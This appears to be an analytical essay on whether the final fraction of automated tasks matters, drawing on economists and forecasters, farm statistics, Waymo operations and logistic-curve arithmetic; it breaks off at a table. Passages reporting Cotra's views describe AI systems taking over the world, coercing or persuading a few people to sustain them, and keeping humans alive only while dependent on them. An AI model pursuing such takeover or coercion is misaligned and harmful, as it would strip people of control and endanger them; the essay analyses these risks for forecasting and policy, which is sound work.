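# Do the Last Tasks to Be Automated Still Matter by the Time They Are Reached?

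## The argument and its premises

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines. It has gone on for more than two centuries, from the spinning frame to the industrial robot to software that drafts contracts. Economists often analyse it one task at a time. A task is a unit of work that a person or a machine can do, such as checking an invoice or welding a seam. A job is a bundle of tasks that one person does. An economy's output comes from a far larger bundle, divided between people and machines.

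Machines seldom take over a whole job, so it helps to think in tasks. The economist Joshua Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, describes a lawyer who no longer spends hours on routine documents and instead spends the time understanding the client's aims and testing a strategy. Gans starts from a remark that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made in May 2026 that if machines do 90 percent of a job, "then everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee discuss the same pattern in physical work in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Lee is a journalist who has reported on self-driving cars and delivery robots. Lee describes a simple robot that does 90 percent of a task while a person sets the box of parts down next to it, so that nobody has to build a robot that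 walks.

A task is automated when a machine does it without a person, at a cost and quality that people accept. The remaining human tasks at a given date are those not yet automated. Full automation means that no human tasks remain within a stated scope, such as one industry or the whole economy.

Full machine autonomy is a different endpoint, at which AI systems and the physical plant they run on could maintain and multiply themselves with no human labour. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, tests for it by asking whether AI systems could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to keep the power stations running, mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips, and build and repair the robots that do all this. They would not have to cut hair or teach children, so machines could reach autonomy while people still did many of the economy's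 tasks. Being able to do the necessary tasks would not be enough for autonomy. Cotra points out that AI systems might be capable of running the power grid through robots while people still ran it themselves, and if those people then died, the machines might struggle to build the robots in time.

How much a leftover task matters depends on how it combines with the other tasks. Economists call two tasks substitutes when more of one makes up for less of the other. For example, a town that is short of bus drivers can run more trains. Two tasks are complements when neither is much use without the other. A bakery can bake ten times as many loaves, but the extra loaves go stale if nobody delivers them. Most pairs of tasks fall somewhere in between. Transformer's *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy* applies the distinction to physical work and intelligence work. It says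 the two are substitutes where a virtual service can easily replace an in-person one, and in those cases heavy automation lowers wages sharply. They are complements where AI systems still need people to give good results.

### The argument in four steps

Most forecasts of automation slow down near the end. Machines may take over 90 or 99 percent of the work and then spend a very long time on the remainder. One response is to treat this delay as a curiosity of no practical weight:

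1. Automation advances along a gradual curve. Machines take over tasks a few at a time, and there is no moment at which most of the remaining work falls to them at once.
2. The last small fraction of tasks takes very long to automate, so that only distant descendants of the people now alive complete it.
3. By then, that fraction contributes little that anyone needs.
4. So the date of full automation matters little, and earlier dates, such as the one at which machines do most of the work, matter more.

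No single author appears to have set out all four steps together, so the list is a reconstruction. The writers who come closest each hold only part of it.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has defended the first step for many years. In remarks reproduced by Econlib (2011), he called the pace of automation "slow, methodical" and denied that the world is at a threshold past which machines will rapidly take over the remaining jobs. In a Reason review of a book by the futurist Martin Ford, he compared the current worry to earlier ones, including one in the 1980s that led him to leave graduate school in physics for nine years of AI research. Workers found new jobs after each one, and he expects them to do so again.

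Hanson (2019), in *Automation As Colonization Wave*, adds a mechanism to this argument from track record. He compares tasks to plots of land. Settlers clear the land next to existing farms because farmers need neighbours to buy from and sell to, so settlement spreads slowly across a continent even when farming methods hardly change. Two tasks are neighbours if the same person does both or if one hands its results to the other. Tasks are easiest to automate when their inputs are regular, their results are easy to judge and their surroundings are calm. Once machines do the neighbouring tasks, a task's inputs tend to become more standard and its surroundings more controlled, which makes it easier to automate. On this view, much of automation is the slow spread, with long delays, of what has long been technically possible. Hanson has since granted that rough terrain would make the spread less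 even, with a rush each time it crossed a mountain into a valley.

The writer at Econlib replied to Hanson that a long S-curve looks straight from near the bottom and bends later. This is a fair objection to predicting the next fifty years from the last fifty. It does less damage to the four-step argument, because an S-curve also flattens near the top, and step 2 describes a long flat top. Someone could expect abrupt change in the middle period and still accept a very slow finish.

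Hanson is also a source for the slow finish. In an essay that Afflictor reposted as *We Remain A Very Long Way From Being Able To Automate*, he cited the steady historical rate and said that automating all jobs remains "a very long way" off. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he put human-level AI at least a century away and perhaps several. If a brain resembles a program of 100,000 lines that spends 90 percent of its running time in just 100 of them, he argued, an engineer who reproduced those 100 lines would have captured most of the activity but would still be far from a working brain, because the other lines are needed to handle rare situations. "I basically think the game is in doing them all", he told his interviewers. His forecast relied on his reading of AI progress up to that point, three years before ChatGPT, but his argument about rare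 cases does not depend on the date.

Lee argues from robotics and business that the last stretch of automation will be long. He expects firms to automate 95 to 99 percent of a worker's job with specialised machines, hire a person for the rest, and then expand that arrangement. Since that works well enough, a firm has little reason to pay for the humanoid robot that would finish the job. The leftover work is also scattered across the world, so if a crucial material comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. The final improvements are hard to schedule too. Lee says that Waymo's self-driving software handled 99 percent of cases correctly ten years ago, and that it proved very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99 percent. Still, his median forecast for full machine autonomy is only 50 years away, in our grandchildren's time, so the "distant descendants" of step 2 fit Hanson's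 timescale better than his.

Neither of them asserts step 3, but the argument depends on it. Step 3 predicts that whatever today's machines leave undone will eventually stop limiting much else. The history of horseshoeing gives this prediction some appeal. In 1850, when horses pulled most of what moved on roads, a forecaster could have named shoeing as a stubborn limit on any plan to mechanise transport. Farriers still shoe horses by hand, but engines replaced the horse, so shoeing now limits only riding and racing. Shoeing lost its importance because an engine is a substitute for a horse. If the leftover task is instead a complement to everything around it, like delivery for the bakery, it does not become less important as time passes.

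The closest published argument to step 3 is in Holden Karnofsky's *Weak point in “most important century”*, an essay on the weakest part of his own case that AI could transform this century. He notes that automation need not reach the whole economy to have extreme effects. It might be enough for AI systems to develop ever better computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes, because these feed one another's growth. People could then keep doing the tasks outside that loop forever without changing the outcome much. This argument is narrower than step 3 because it makes a leftover task harmless by virtue of its place in production, not because a few centuries have passed. Karnofsky concedes that the tasks left to people inside the loop would have to form "quite a small and limited set".

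Cotra defends the second half of step 4, that earlier dates matter more. In the exchange with Lee, she calls full machine autonomy "a pretty late milestone" and expects one or more weaker milestones to be more relevant to policy. She wants to know how many people it takes to sustain a given population of AI systems, and whether those people need expertise or could follow instructions through an earpiece. She guesses that it now takes tens of millions. If the number fell to thousands or hundreds, AI systems trying to take over could rely on a few people they had coerced or persuaded. This argument doesn't depend on step 3. The earlier dates can matter most even if the last tasks stay vital to the end, because Cotra is concerned with how few people it takes to do them.

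### "Far off" and "unimportant"

The four steps make it easy to conflate two conclusions, though a person can accept either without the other. The first is that full machine autonomy is far off. The second is that its arrival is unimportant, whenever it comes.

In 2019, Hanson thought human-level AI, which is not quite the same as machine autonomy, was at least a century away. He also told AI Impacts that AI will be "a big fraction of the world when it shows up". He advised putting off most of the work on its risks because people will know more later and have more resources to spend. He asked his interviewers to imagine setting people in the year 1000 to work on nuclear war. That effort would have been absurd, yet nuclear weapons mattered no less when they came. So a distant event can be a poor thing to plan for now and still matter greatly to the people who live through it.

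The opposite combination is just as consistent. Someone might expect full machine autonomy within a few years and think its arrival will change little, because everything decisive will have happened by then. Some of Cotra's claims support this view. She finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world, and keep control of it, while they still depended on people for key physical tasks. She also expects an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work, people do odd jobs, and nobody can tell how replaceable those people are. Full autonomy might then arrive without anyone noticing, which would make it seem less like a turning point.

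Cotra does not draw that conclusion. She thinks AI systems will more likely than not reach full autonomy within ten years, and that this matters because systems that killed every human before reaching it would also destroy themselves. On her account, the last few human tasks give AI systems a reason to keep some humans alive. A small fraction of production would then matter a great deal, which is hard to reconcile with step 3 no matter when full autonomy arrives.

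The one connection between the two conclusions is that the four-step argument uses "far off" as a reason for "unimportant": the long delay is supposed to give the leftover tasks time to lose their importance. Someone who shares Cotra's timeline therefore cannot use this argument to dismiss the last tasks, though other arguments might work. A long delay is also not enough by itself to make a task unimportant. If people in the year 2300 still depend on a task that no machine can do, it will not have become trivial, and they may well be paying more for it than anyone does today.

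One can accept the long delay and still draw the opposite conclusion, that the last tasks may be the ones that hold everything else back. Karnofsky fears that the 1 percent of research work AI cannot do might "bottleneck" the other 99 percent. The economist Benjamin Jones argues in Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks* that automation always leaves bottlenecks that only people can clear.

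## What "the last fraction of production" measures

The 99 percent in Karnofsky's worry about research has no unit. AI systems could automate 99 percent of the items on a list of research tasks, or 99 percent of the hours that researchers now work, and these might be quite different achievements. Step 3 of the argument has the same gap. It predicts that the last fraction of production will contribute little, and there are at least four ways to measure that fraction:

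- The task share is the number of remaining human tasks divided by the number of all tasks on a stated list.
- The hours share is the fraction of working time that goes to them. People end up spending all their working time on whatever machines don't do, so the hours have to come from a base year, before machines took over the rest.
- The cost share is the fraction of total spending that pays for them at the prices of the day.
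- The removal loss is the fraction of output that would disappear if nobody did them.

Some forecasting models measure automation by the share of tasks that machines do. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could automate an economy, orders tasks by complexity along a line and assumes that more computing power for training moves machines further along it. Its main measure of progress is the fraction of the line that machines have covered. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) uses a similar line, running from 0 to 1, with machines doing everything up to a frontier and people doing the rest. It also tracks labour's share of income, which depends on wages, the price of capital and how well one task replaces another. People's share of tasks and labour's share of income both reach zero when the frontier reaches the end of the line, but before that they can differ widely.

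A task's share of hours can also differ from its share of costs. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) estimates how much labour a task takes by multiplying the number of people in an occupation by the fraction of their time they spend on it. To estimate what the task costs, it also uses the occupation's wage. An hour of surgery adds as much to total hours as an hour of mopping the operating theatre floor, but it adds far more to total costs.

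### Farming by each measure

Farming in a rich country shows how much the four measures can differ. The task share is the hardest to pin down, because it depends on how finely the list of tasks is divided. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) sorts all US employment into twelve broad categories, one of which combines farming and mining, so together they make up a twelfth of that list. The paper also uses an official index of about 35,000 job titles, on which the fraction could be quite different.

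The share of jobs, a fair proxy for the share of hours, is much smaller than a twelfth. Arkansas Farm Bureau's *More Than Food* puts direct agricultural employment in the United States at about 2.5 million jobs, less than 2 percent of the total.

The cost share is smaller still. According to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Ag and Food Sectors and the Economy*, American farms contributed $222.3 billion to GDP in 2023, about 0.8 percent. Part of that is a return on land and machinery. In a separate report, the agency puts the pay of farm and ranch employees at $40 billion, which would be roughly 0.14 percent of GDP. That leaves out what self-employed farmers earn from their work, so the cost share of human farm work probably lies between the two percentages. Even within the food business, farms added only 6.7 cents of the value in each dollar that people spent on American-grown food in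 2024, the agency estimates.

The removal loss for agriculture is 100 percent. Cotra points out that if nobody could do any of the work people now do in agriculture, the seed drills and combine harvesters would sit idle and everyone would starve, just as people would have in the year 1000. *Will Automation Lead To Economic Crisis?* (2019) roughly estimates that farming made up around 70 percent of employment before 1400. So several centuries of machinery have cut farming's share of jobs from most of the workforce to almost none of it in the richest countries, while the removal loss has stayed at 100 percent.

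This test supposes that no human can do the work, which is a harsher condition than all the current farmers leaving. If they left and others could take over, the country might lose a harvest or two while the newcomers learned. The test must also specify where farming stops, because imports would make up some of the shortfall if only American farms stopped, but nothing would if farms stopped everywhere.

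The 100 percent is also a fraction of farm output, not of the whole economy's output. Farming's 0.8 percent share of GDP understates what the economy would lose without farm output, because food manufacturers, restaurants and textile mills all use what farms grow. Agriculture and its related industries made up 5.5 percent of GDP in 2023, and food accounted for 12.9 percent of household spending in 2024. Even these larger figures are far below the full loss, since people with nothing to eat could not work in other industries either.

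Counting only the work done on farms also leaves out the people who produce the supplies and services that farms buy. The USDA Economic Research Service puts those people's pay at $118.7 billion, nearly three times the pay of employees on the farms themselves. A farm with nobody working on it would still depend on them, unless machines had replaced them too.

### Why the losses do not add up to 100 percent

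The removal loss does not show how to divide credit for the harvest between people and machines. Even if removing the people would eliminate the entire harvest, the machines still contribute to it. Cotra notes that yields would probably also fall by well over 90 percent if farmers had to give up their machines and work like medieval peasants. The two losses add up to more than 190 percent because a driver and a tractor need each other, so the same bushel of wheat is counted as lost whichever one is missing.

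A little algebra shows what the total depends on. Economists describe how easily one task makes up for another by the elasticity of substitution, written σ. Tasks with σ above 1 are substitutes and tasks with σ below 1 are complements. Take the standard textbook formula, in which σ is the same everywhere, and suppose that the remaining human tasks have a cost share of s. If σ is above 1 and nothing else changes, removing those tasks leaves a fraction of output equal to

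(1 − s)^(σ/(σ − 1)).

Suppose human tasks have a cost share of 1 percent. If people and machines are perfect substitutes, the exponent is 1, so removing the people reduces output by 1 percent and removing the machines reduces it by 99 percent. The two losses add up to exactly 100 percent only in this case. With σ at 2, removing the people reduces output by about 2 percent, and with σ at 1.1, by more than 10 percent. If σ is 1 or lower, output falls to zero, even though human tasks still account for only 1 percent of spending.

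So the cost share is a good guide to the effect of small changes but can be a poor guide to the effect of large ones. With σ at exactly 1 and the same 1 percent cost share, halving the amount of human work lowers output by about 0.7 percent, but removing all of it stops production. Real economies do not have a single σ, and people find ways around a shortage if they have time, so these numbers only illustrate the gap between the two measures.

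An essential task is one without which output falls to zero, however little anyone spends on it. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) uses "essential" differently, classifying work as "bottleneck" or "supplementary" by whether it is essential for unhindered growth as computing power expands. A task can meet one definition but not the other. In the textbook case with σ = 1, output falls to zero without the human tasks, but a fixed amount of them is enough for output to grow without limit as machines multiply. The first definition is relevant to what happens if people disappear, and Restrepo's to how large the economy can get.

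### Today's weights and later ones

Every measure discussed so far depends on the date chosen. "The last 1 percent" usually means 1 percent of today's tasks, weighted by today's jobs or prices, but step 3 is a prediction about a time that may be centuries away.

A change in prices alone can change a task's share of spending. Suppose a country spends $1 of every $100 on some task. If the task becomes ten times as expensive while other prices stay the same, and people buy the same amount of everything, the country spends $10 of every $109 on it, or about 9 percent. If people stop wanting it, its share falls to zero. A forecaster who knows only that the task is 1 percent of spending today cannot tell which will happen. That depends largely on whether the task complements the things that machines make cheap, since spending tends to shift towards scarce complements.

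The mix of work has already changed greatly within a century. Wyatt and Hecker (2006) found in *Occupational Changes* that professional, managerial, clerical, sales and service workers, excluding private household servants, grew from one-quarter of US employment in 1910 to three-quarters in 2000. A list of tasks weighted by the jobs of 1910 would have given only about a quarter of its weight to the kinds of work most American workers did in 2000.

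Tasks can also drop off the list without any machine taking them over. The economist James Bessen followed the 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census to see which had disappeared. The World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* (2017) reports that automation had eliminated only one of them, the elevator operator. Boardinghouse keepers disappeared because people no longer wanted the service, and telegraph operators because the telegraph became obsolete. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* gives Bessen's totals as 32 occupations lost to lack of demand and five to obsolescence. The line between obsolescence and automation is debatable, since other machines now carry the messages. Counting whole occupations also misses the many tasks that machines took over within the ones that survived. Still, a forecaster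 in 1950 who assumed that boardinghouse keeping would remain until a machine could do it would have been wrong.

The weights also depend on what the economy is meant to produce. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*, an analysis of whether robots could build more robots without human labour, starts from US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. It replaces human labour with chips and robots and works out what such an economy would have to make to reproduce itself. Consumer goods and most services drop out, so waiters, teachers and lawyers have almost no weight, while construction and heavy industry dominate. AI systems that could do 90 percent of today's jobs but could not repair a machine might be a long way from running that economy, even though they would score very well on a list weighted by today's employment.

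### New work and the "final" task

The list also gets longer. The US Census Bureau keeps an index of job titles to classify the jobs people report on census forms. Autor and colleagues compared successive editions and removed titles that only reworded old ones. The new titles included "airplane designer" in 1950, "mental-health counselor" in 1970 and "technician, wind turbine" in 2010. They estimate that roughly 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had job titles added to the index after 1940. The figure was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent in production work.

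The 60 percent figure is probably too high. The bureau does not report how many people hold each title, so Autor and colleagues assumed that if a tenth of the titles in an occupation were new, a tenth of its workers held them. They have since checked this method against what individual workers wrote on survey forms. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (2026) reports that 18.3 percent of workers in 2011–2023 had jobs introduced since 1970, while the older method gives about one in three. The recent count cannot provide a corrected figure for the whole period because it begins in 1970, and it errs on the low side because it requires a closer match to class a job as new.

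A new job title can also describe an old task. People had long chosen wine for restaurant guests when "sommelier" entered the index in 2010, but until then too few workers had given it as their occupation. Autor and colleagues say that new work often consists of new expertise within an existing activity, such as wiring solar panels, or of a niche that has grown. The index can't be used to measure how much work has disappeared, because the bureau doesn't systematically remove extinct titles.

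Even with these discounts, the evidence makes it hard to call any task "final". A forecaster in 1940 who listed every kind of job in the country and predicted when machines would do them all would have left out the jobs of at least 18 percent of recent workers, and perhaps many more. Machines could have taken over the last job on that list while millions of people worked at jobs that weren't on it. If new kinds of work keep appearing, there may be no last task, only a changing set of tasks that machines do not do yet.

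However, new human work could stop appearing. Autor and colleagues discuss a possibility described by Daniel Susskind, in which machines take over more and more tasks until labour's share of income falls to zero. Their 2024 study gives some reason to take this seriously. Inventions that improved what an occupation could offer led to new job titles, while inventions that automated its tasks did not, so automation does not automatically create new human work. The study could not measure new tasks that go straight to machines, and sufficiently capable AI systems might take most new tasks that way. People have kept finding new things to do since 1940, but the machines of that period could not learn a new job as readily as a person could.

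### One person left in film-making

A thought experiment about film-making illustrates these difficulties. Machines do all the work except that of one employee, Hilda, who is unusually good at prompting special effects, or perhaps at making the small changes that rescue a script. Under the strict definition, film-making becomes fully automated on the day Hilda leaves.

We may learn little about machines from that date. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* treats automation as a cost-minimization problem, in which a firm compares the cost of a model accurate enough to do a task with what it pays people to do it. Replacing Hilda would save the studio only one salary. If a model that matched her would cost more than that, the studio has no reason to build it, and she could stay for decades after everyone has stopped thinking of films as human work. The task share, the hours share and the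 cost share would all be close to zero for that whole time.

To apply the removal test, suppose Hilda resigns. If the films come out on schedule and audiences barely notice, machines had already automated film-making in any sense that a forecaster should care about. If production stops because only she can catch a fault that ruins every film, the industry depends on her completely. If production stops because the law requires a human signature, the studio needs a person but not her abilities, and a change in the law would remove that need.

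Cotra has used a test of this sort for AI research. She counted it as fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and progress would slow by less than 25 percent. She admits that the threshold is arbitrary, but the test is still more useful than asking whether any technical staff remain, because it allows for a Hilda whose departure would slow progress only a little.

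An opinion column in The Nerve describes two recent features, *Hell Grind* and *Dreams of Violets*, made without human screenwriters, camera crew, designers or performers. The second reportedly cost less than $2,000. The column doesn't list directors or producers among the missing trades, and a San Francisco start-up produced *Hell Grind*, so at least one person probably still did Hilda's job. The columnist would not give either film three stars. A removal loss is meaningful only once output has been defined. Removing those trades lost nothing if output means finished features, but the loss may have been severe if it means films that people are glad to have watched.

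Step 3 needs this last measure because the remaining human tasks will contribute little that anyone needs only if little would be lost when nobody did them, given the technology and tasks that exist at that date. A small share of tasks or hours today can't establish that. Neither can a small share of costs in the future, since farm work has a tiny cost share now and people would starve without it. Step 3 also has to specify which output is meant, because human tasks that people would miss badly might make no difference to whether machines could keep themselves running.

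## Whether automation is gradual and its last stretch long

Steps 1 and 2 are supposed to show that the last tasks are very far off. Step 1 claims that machines improve steadily and that they take over only a few tasks at a time. The evidence for the first claim is better than the evidence for the second.

### Hanson's case for small steps

Hanson's case for gradual automation starts from innovation in general. He told AI Impacts that progress is seldom "lumpy", by which he means that a few big discoveries account for most of it. Most papers get few citations, and by his account the most cited ones get a fairly small fraction of the total, in mathematics as much as in other fields. The speed and efficiency of the best available locomotive have risen fairly smoothly since about 1800. Big ideas usually need many small ones before they work, so their effect is spread over years.

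Hanson expects the same of AI because he thinks of intelligence as a large collection of specialised tools. If most of the value lies in tools with narrow uses, most progress will come from improving them. He grants that someone who thinks intelligence is fundamentally simple should expect a "mother lode" that researchers have yet to find. He suspects that academics like this idea because they admire elegant theories, whereas firms and organisms succeed by getting many small things right. A new architecture would be evidence against his view if it made an AI system ten or a hundred times better than its rivals, but not if it made the system only 10 percent better.

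This is reasonable evidence about the pace of invention, but weaker evidence about automation. Citations measure the attention of other researchers, and a locomotive does only one job. A long series of small improvements to a single general system could still make it good enough for thousands of tasks at about the same time.

Hanson also has evidence about jobs from *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (Scholl and Hanson, 2019), which used O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. At various times between 1999 and 2019, experts rated how automated a job was on a scale from one to five. Scholl and Hanson collected 1,505 of these ratings, covering 832 types of job, and looked for features that predicted them.

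Pay, employment and two published measures of vulnerability to automation together explained about 15 percent of the variation in jobs' automation ratings. The best 25 O*NET features explained about 55 percent. The strongest was whether the speed of equipment sets the worker's pace, which relates more to machinery such as conveyor belts than to AI. Neither the best predictors nor the average rating changed significantly in twenty years, and increases in a job's automation did not predict changes in its pay or employment. Scholl and Hanson concluded that there was no evidence yet of an automation revolution.

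The jobs themselves did shift towards features that go with automation, by enough to raise the expected rating by about a third of a standard deviation. This finding is behind Hanson's comparison of automation to settlers spreading across a continent. It is odd, though, that the ratings did not move too. A caveat in Hanson's own summary, Overcoming Bias' *Automation*, may explain the gap. The experts' standards may have drifted, in which case automation "may have increased greatly". Someone who called bookkeeping moderately automated in 1999 might have said the same in 2019, when software did far more of it.

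The data are also thin, with fewer than two reports per job over two decades. They are decent evidence that nothing dramatic had happened to the average job by 2019, but they don't cover what has happened since.

### Many tasks at once

AI systems have become more general, which is the best reason to doubt that machines take over only a few tasks at a time. A welding robot automates only welding, but a firm can use a single language model to draft contracts, sort complaints and write code, and the model may get better at all three when its developer improves it.

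*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested two accounts of how such progress happens. In a "crashing wave", AI systems quickly go from nearly always failing at a narrow set of tasks to nearly always succeeding at them. In a "rising tide", they improve more gradually, and at short and long tasks at the same time.

The researchers took more than 6,000 O*NET tasks that involve text and that a language model could plausibly speed up. They turned these into about 12,000 concrete examples and gave each one to five models from a pool of 41. People with experience of the work then rated the answers from one to nine, producing over 60,000 evaluations. A score of seven or more meant a manager could use the answer without edits.

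About 60 percent of the answers passed. Success rates fell only slightly as tasks got longer. If models succeed at a task 60 percent of the time, they succeed about 53 percent of the time at one that takes a person ten times as long. Earlier work by METR on software and research tasks had found a steeper decline, about four times as steep when Mertens and colleagues re-estimated it. Success rates also rose quickly over time. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models went from 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70 percent by the third quarter of 2025. If that pace continued, success rates would reach 88 to 97 percent by 2030, depending on task length.

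These results support half of step 1, because progress was gradual but did not come a few tasks at a time. The length of task that models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, so they would reach any given rate on ten-hour tasks only about nine months after reaching it on one-hour tasks. (Success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, so a small gain in success produces a large gain in length. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure speed by the success rate itself.) Newer models also improved by similar amounts in most families of jobs, whereas Hanson's settlers clear one plot and then the plot next to it.

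Gradual progress in ability could therefore lead to abrupt changes in use. Employers in many trades might not rely on a model until it succeeds 95 percent of the time, and models could pass that mark in most of those trades within a few years.

However, the study tested the models under favourable conditions. The prompts contained all the information a task required, and the models did not have to open files, deal with colleagues or write more than 700 words. The study measured what models can do, not what firms have adopted, and it left out purely physical work. An average success rate of 95 percent could also mean either that models fail at every task one time in twenty or that they fail at one task in twenty every time. The difference matters for step 2 because only in the second case are there particular tasks that people have to keep doing.

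AI companies' self-reported figures suggest faster change in their own research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, and people still supervised the work. If the measure is sound, a rise that large in six months is hard to call gradual.

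OpenAI's figures fit a slow finish better. The company announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". But Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. An intervention could be a one-line correction or an afternoon's work, and how close these tasks are to full automation depends heavily on which it was.

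### Rare cases and bundled tasks

Self-driving is the best-known example of a long finish. Lee estimates that Waymo's software handled 99 percent of cases correctly a decade ago, which suggests how long the rest has taken. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, now runs a driverless service. It says it operates in 15 US metropolitan areas and provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week (UA.News, *Waymo to add nearly 250 square miles to robotaxi service areas*), up from about 50,000 in May 2024 (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*). The current total is plausible, since data from California's regulator show about 357,000 rides a week in that state alone in September 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

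Ridership rose tenfold in about two years, after many years in which most people never saw a driverless taxi. The software had probably been improving throughout those years. But a taxi that needs a driver for one trip in a hundred still needs a driver on board, so most of that improvement saved no labour until the software was good enough to run the taxi without one.

The service still uses remote workers, and a car that meets a blocked lane or an odd construction zone can send them a request for advice. Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* reports that in February 2026 about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or roughly one for every 43 cars. About half of them were in the Philippines. The workers supply information, while the car's own system stays in control of the driving. Sims's *Waymo admits that its autopilot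 is often just guys from the Philippines* got this wrong in an early version, which he later corrected.

Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. If Waymo had the same number on duty when it reached 500,000 rides a week, each ride would have received about 1.4 minutes of human help. *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (Guillaud, 2026) reports that the rival service Cruise once had 1.5 workers per car, who stepped in every two to five kilometres. The two companies may not have counted the same kinds of staff, but the gap is large enough to suggest real progress. That progress would be easier to judge if Waymo disclosed how often its cars request help.

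Rare cases take a long time to resolve partly because they seldom come up. Waymo adds about 50 million driverless miles each quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that rate, its cars would meet a situation that arises once in 50 million miles about four times a year, and one a hundred times rarer about once in 25 years. A larger fleet would meet the rarer one sooner.

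Some rare events also affect many cars at once. Guillaud describes two occasions when Waymo's cars blocked traffic in San Francisco, one during a blackout in December and the other on the Fourth of July. On the Fourth, fireworks and traffic jams confused the cars and ran down many of their batteries, which made the jams worse. One helper for every 43 cars may be plenty on an ordinary evening but far too few during events like these.

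The same cars show that driving is only part of a taxi driver's job. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a passenger who dozed off on his way home and woke to find Los Angeles firefighters opening the door. A human driver would have turned round and woken him. Depot workers also have to clean the cars, update them and fetch the ones that get stranded. Few of these tasks appear in a benchmark of driving skill, but they would have to be automated before the service could run without people.

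Office work has the same problem. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, asked why people still wrote their own emails in 2025, when the best models could complete about half of a set of software tasks that take a person an hour. Its analyst went through emails he had received. Answering one about a possible job required knowing whether he wanted the job and when he was free. Following up a conversation about a project required knowing what the two people had said. Writing the email is easy to automate, but supplying the context might mean recording people's conversations all day, which would create privacy problems. Splitting work into smaller pieces doesn't solve this. A machine that could do every one-second task still could not run the economy, because each piece depends on what came before it.

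More tasks remain to be automated when the required reliability is higher. METR's hour-long horizon in that comparison was measured at a 50 percent success rate. At 80 percent it fell to about 15 minutes, and Epoch AI extrapolates that at 99 percent it would have been under a minute. Newer models have much longer horizons. Data from Mertens and colleagues show a similar pattern on other tasks. Models that succeeded 70 percent of the time on tasks of an hour and a half reached 80 percent only on tasks of about five minutes or less.

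The remaining work could still be automated. A firm that holds its meetings online already has much of the context for its emails on record, roughly as Hanson's theory of neighbouring tasks would predict. How hard firms try to automate the remaining work also depends on what that work costs them.

### Whether task difficulty has an upper bound

Rare cases and missing context could slow the last stretch of automation, but whether it is ever completed depends on how hard the hardest tasks are. Korinek and Suh (2024) model this in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* by ordering tasks by complexity, as *GATE* does. They suggest measuring complexity by the computing power a machine needs to do a task, and assume that the maximum complexity machines can handle grows exponentially.

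Suppose the frontier moves up tenfold every ten years. If the hardest human task is a hundred times as complex as those at today's frontier, machines reach it in 20 years, no matter how many tasks are nearly as complex. Now suppose there is no hardest task, and each tenfold advance automates half of the remaining tasks. If people do 40 percent of tasks today, they do 20 percent after ten years and 10 percent after twenty. After a century they do about 0.04 percent, and the share never reaches zero.

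Korinek and Suh simulate automation both with and without a long last stretch. In their "business-as-usual" scenario, the complexity of tasks has no upper bound, and the share of tasks left to people starts at about 39 percent and falls by 1 percent a year. That share would take about 137 years to reach 10 percent and about 367 years to reach 1 percent, so the last tasks would be left to distant descendants. In the two scenarios with an upper bound, machines do every task within 20 years in one and within 5 in the other, a range based on a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023. A fourth scenario combines a quick burst of automation with a long tail, which might happen if AI systems soon took over most office work but not the rest.

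An upper bound on task difficulty does not guarantee full automation. Korinek and Suh assume the rate at which the frontier advances in this model, and if real progress stalled below the hardest task, machines would never reach it. Even without a stall, reaching it in finite time could take a thousand years.

There is plausibly a limit to how complex the tasks people do with their brains can be, because, as Korinek and Suh point out, the brain has finite computing capacity.

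New jobs do not necessarily change this. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of old elementary tasks, such as deciding what one wants and judging whether an answer is good enough.

The claim that the tail of unautomated tasks is endless is easier to defend if people choose to keep those tasks for themselves. Korinek and Suh suggest that a society might keep human priests, judges and lawmakers even if machines could do the work. If the tail consists of tasks that people refuse to hand over, its length is weak evidence of when machines could keep themselves going without people.

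### The last few percent on a logistic curve

Forecasters often draw the S-curve of automation as a logistic curve, on which the ratio of automated to remaining tasks grows by the same percentage every year.

If going from 10 percent automated to 90 percent takes 20 years, the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks rises 81-fold, from 1:9 to 9:1, or about 25 percent a year. At that rate, going from 90 to 99 percent takes about 11 more years, because the ratio has to rise another 11-fold, from 9:1 to 99:1. Each further nine (99.9 percent, then 99.99 percent, and so on) takes about 10.5 years. The table also shows how much an economy would grow in the meantime at two different rates.

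| Share of tasks automated | Years | Growth of the economy at 3% a year | Growth of the economy at 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 90% | 20 | 1.8-fold | 38-fold |
| 90% to 99% | 10.9 | 1.4-fold | 7.3-fold |
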